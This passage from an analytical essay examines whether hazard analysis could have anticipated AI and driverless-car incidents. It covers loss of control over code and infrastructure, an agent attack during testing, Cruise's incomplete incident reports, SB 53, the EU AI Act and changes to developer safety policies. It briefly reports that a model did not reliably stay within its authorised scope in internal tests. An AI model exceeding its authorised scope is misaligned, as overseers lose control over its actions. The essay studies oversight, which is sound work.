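The anticipated hazard that best matches the incidents is a mismatch between safeguards and capabilities. Carlucci and colleagues turned this hazard into a constraint requiring safeguards to be calibrated at all times to what the deployed model can actually do. A company that had enforced this constraint for its test environments might have prevented some of the incidents. But the constraint is hard to check because the company has to know what the model can do, and it may be running the test to find out.

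They drew the boundary of their analysis around the developer and concentrated on two losses: the leak of the developer's intellectual property and the loss of human control over its code and infrastructure. They treated harm to society as a matter for a higher-level system. This kept the analysis manageable, but a safety team that adopted the same boundary would have less reason to ask what its agents could do to another company. The analysis also covered an agent working for its developer, whereas the July attack happened during a test.

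Both companies' incidents happened during testing, so a hazard analysis done between testing and release would have been too late to prevent them. Testing such agents can itself cause a loss, so somebody needs to analyse the test's hazards before it starts.

### What a match after the event is worth

It is easy to be too impressed by a table like the one above. Suppose an analysis lists eight hazards, and each is broad enough to fit a quarter of all the incidents that might plausibly occur (an invented figure). If the hazards overlap only by chance, the probability that a given incident fits at least one is

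1 − 0.75<sup>8</sup> = 0.90

An analyst with no special insight would then have a match for nine incidents in ten. Whoever makes the comparison can also choose which features of the incident to compare and which publications to search, and tends to remember the entries that fit. The Cruise reconstruction has the same problem. The prompts led to the trapped pedestrian in a few steps, but an analyst in 2021 would have followed hundreds of other prompts as carefully, and most would have led to nothing that later happened.

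A prospective test, such as checking the sepsis developers' dated lists against later misses, would avoid much of this. No such test is known for an AI system, although a company may have done one privately. Rismani and colleagues intend analysts to repeat STPA throughout a system's life and to monitor for new hazards, but their three case studies do not include such a later check. Barrett and colleagues analyze an imaginary agency, and Carlucci and colleagues a generic company, so neither analysis can be checked against an incident history.

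A test of whether hazards can be anticipated before release should score hazard types, causal paths and frequencies separately, since a list of predicted hazards could do well on types and badly on the other two. The assessors would also have to count the incidents the list missed and the predicted hazards that never occurred.

Waiting for serious accidents would take too long, but near misses could provide enough data to test a list of predicted hazards. NHTSA analysed 2,759 reports about Cruise's vehicles, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian and five involved a collision. If Cruise had finalised such a list before its driverless service began, an assessor could have compared it with more than a thousand events instead of five. Many of those events would be mild and alike, so they would provide less evidence about the worst cases, but the assessor could still use them to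 check whether the analysts had understood how the cars behave around people.

### Who has to act

A correct finding can prevent harm only if someone with authority acts on it. On 3 October, the day after the crash, Cruise's safety and engineering teams raised the question of grounding the fleet until they had a fix. According to Luu's notes, the chief executive and the chief operating officer refused. The chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event", which was true by Cruise's later estimate, but the company already knew that its software could keep driving with a person under the car. Cruise stopped driverless operations on 26 October, two days after California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its permits.

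Regulators could have acted sooner if they had known more. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October, but in its meetings with NHTSA and the motor vehicle department, Cruise played a video without pointing out the dragging. Connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the whole video. Cruise's one-day and ten-day written reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging either. This is a serious problem with relying on incident reports instead of prior analysis, because the company with the most to lose usually writes the first report.

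#### What the law requires

American road safety rules still rely more on crash reports than on analysis done beforehand. After an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that NHTSA require developers to submit safety self-assessments before testing on public roads, and that NHTSA evaluate those assessments. According to btw.media (2026), crash reporting was mandatory but these recommendations were still open on 15 July 2026.

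For the most capable general-purpose models, California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks that assess catastrophic risk, including loss of control. Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that sign commit to evaluating and mitigating systemic risks. A developer could satisfy both sets of rules without drawing a control structure. The Code's definition of loss of control, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Carlucci and colleagues think neither SB 53 nor the Code defines loss of control precisely enough for consistent oversight.

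The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring hazard analysis. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, and to update that work with data from monitoring after release. Combining the two is sensible, but the weak point is "reasonably foreseeable", because a developer who considers a scenario too far-fetched will leave it out in good faith. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

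#### What developers have promised

Companies' own policies could fill the gap, but companies can change them. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under such a policy, whether a finding stops development depends partly on a competitor's progress, which a hazard analysis of the company's own system would not cover.

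Developers sometimes hold back a model before release. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision-makers had test results to act on, however, and the Hugging Face attack had happened only two months earlier. Executives have much less reason to accept a delay because of a loss scenario that nobody has yet seen happen.
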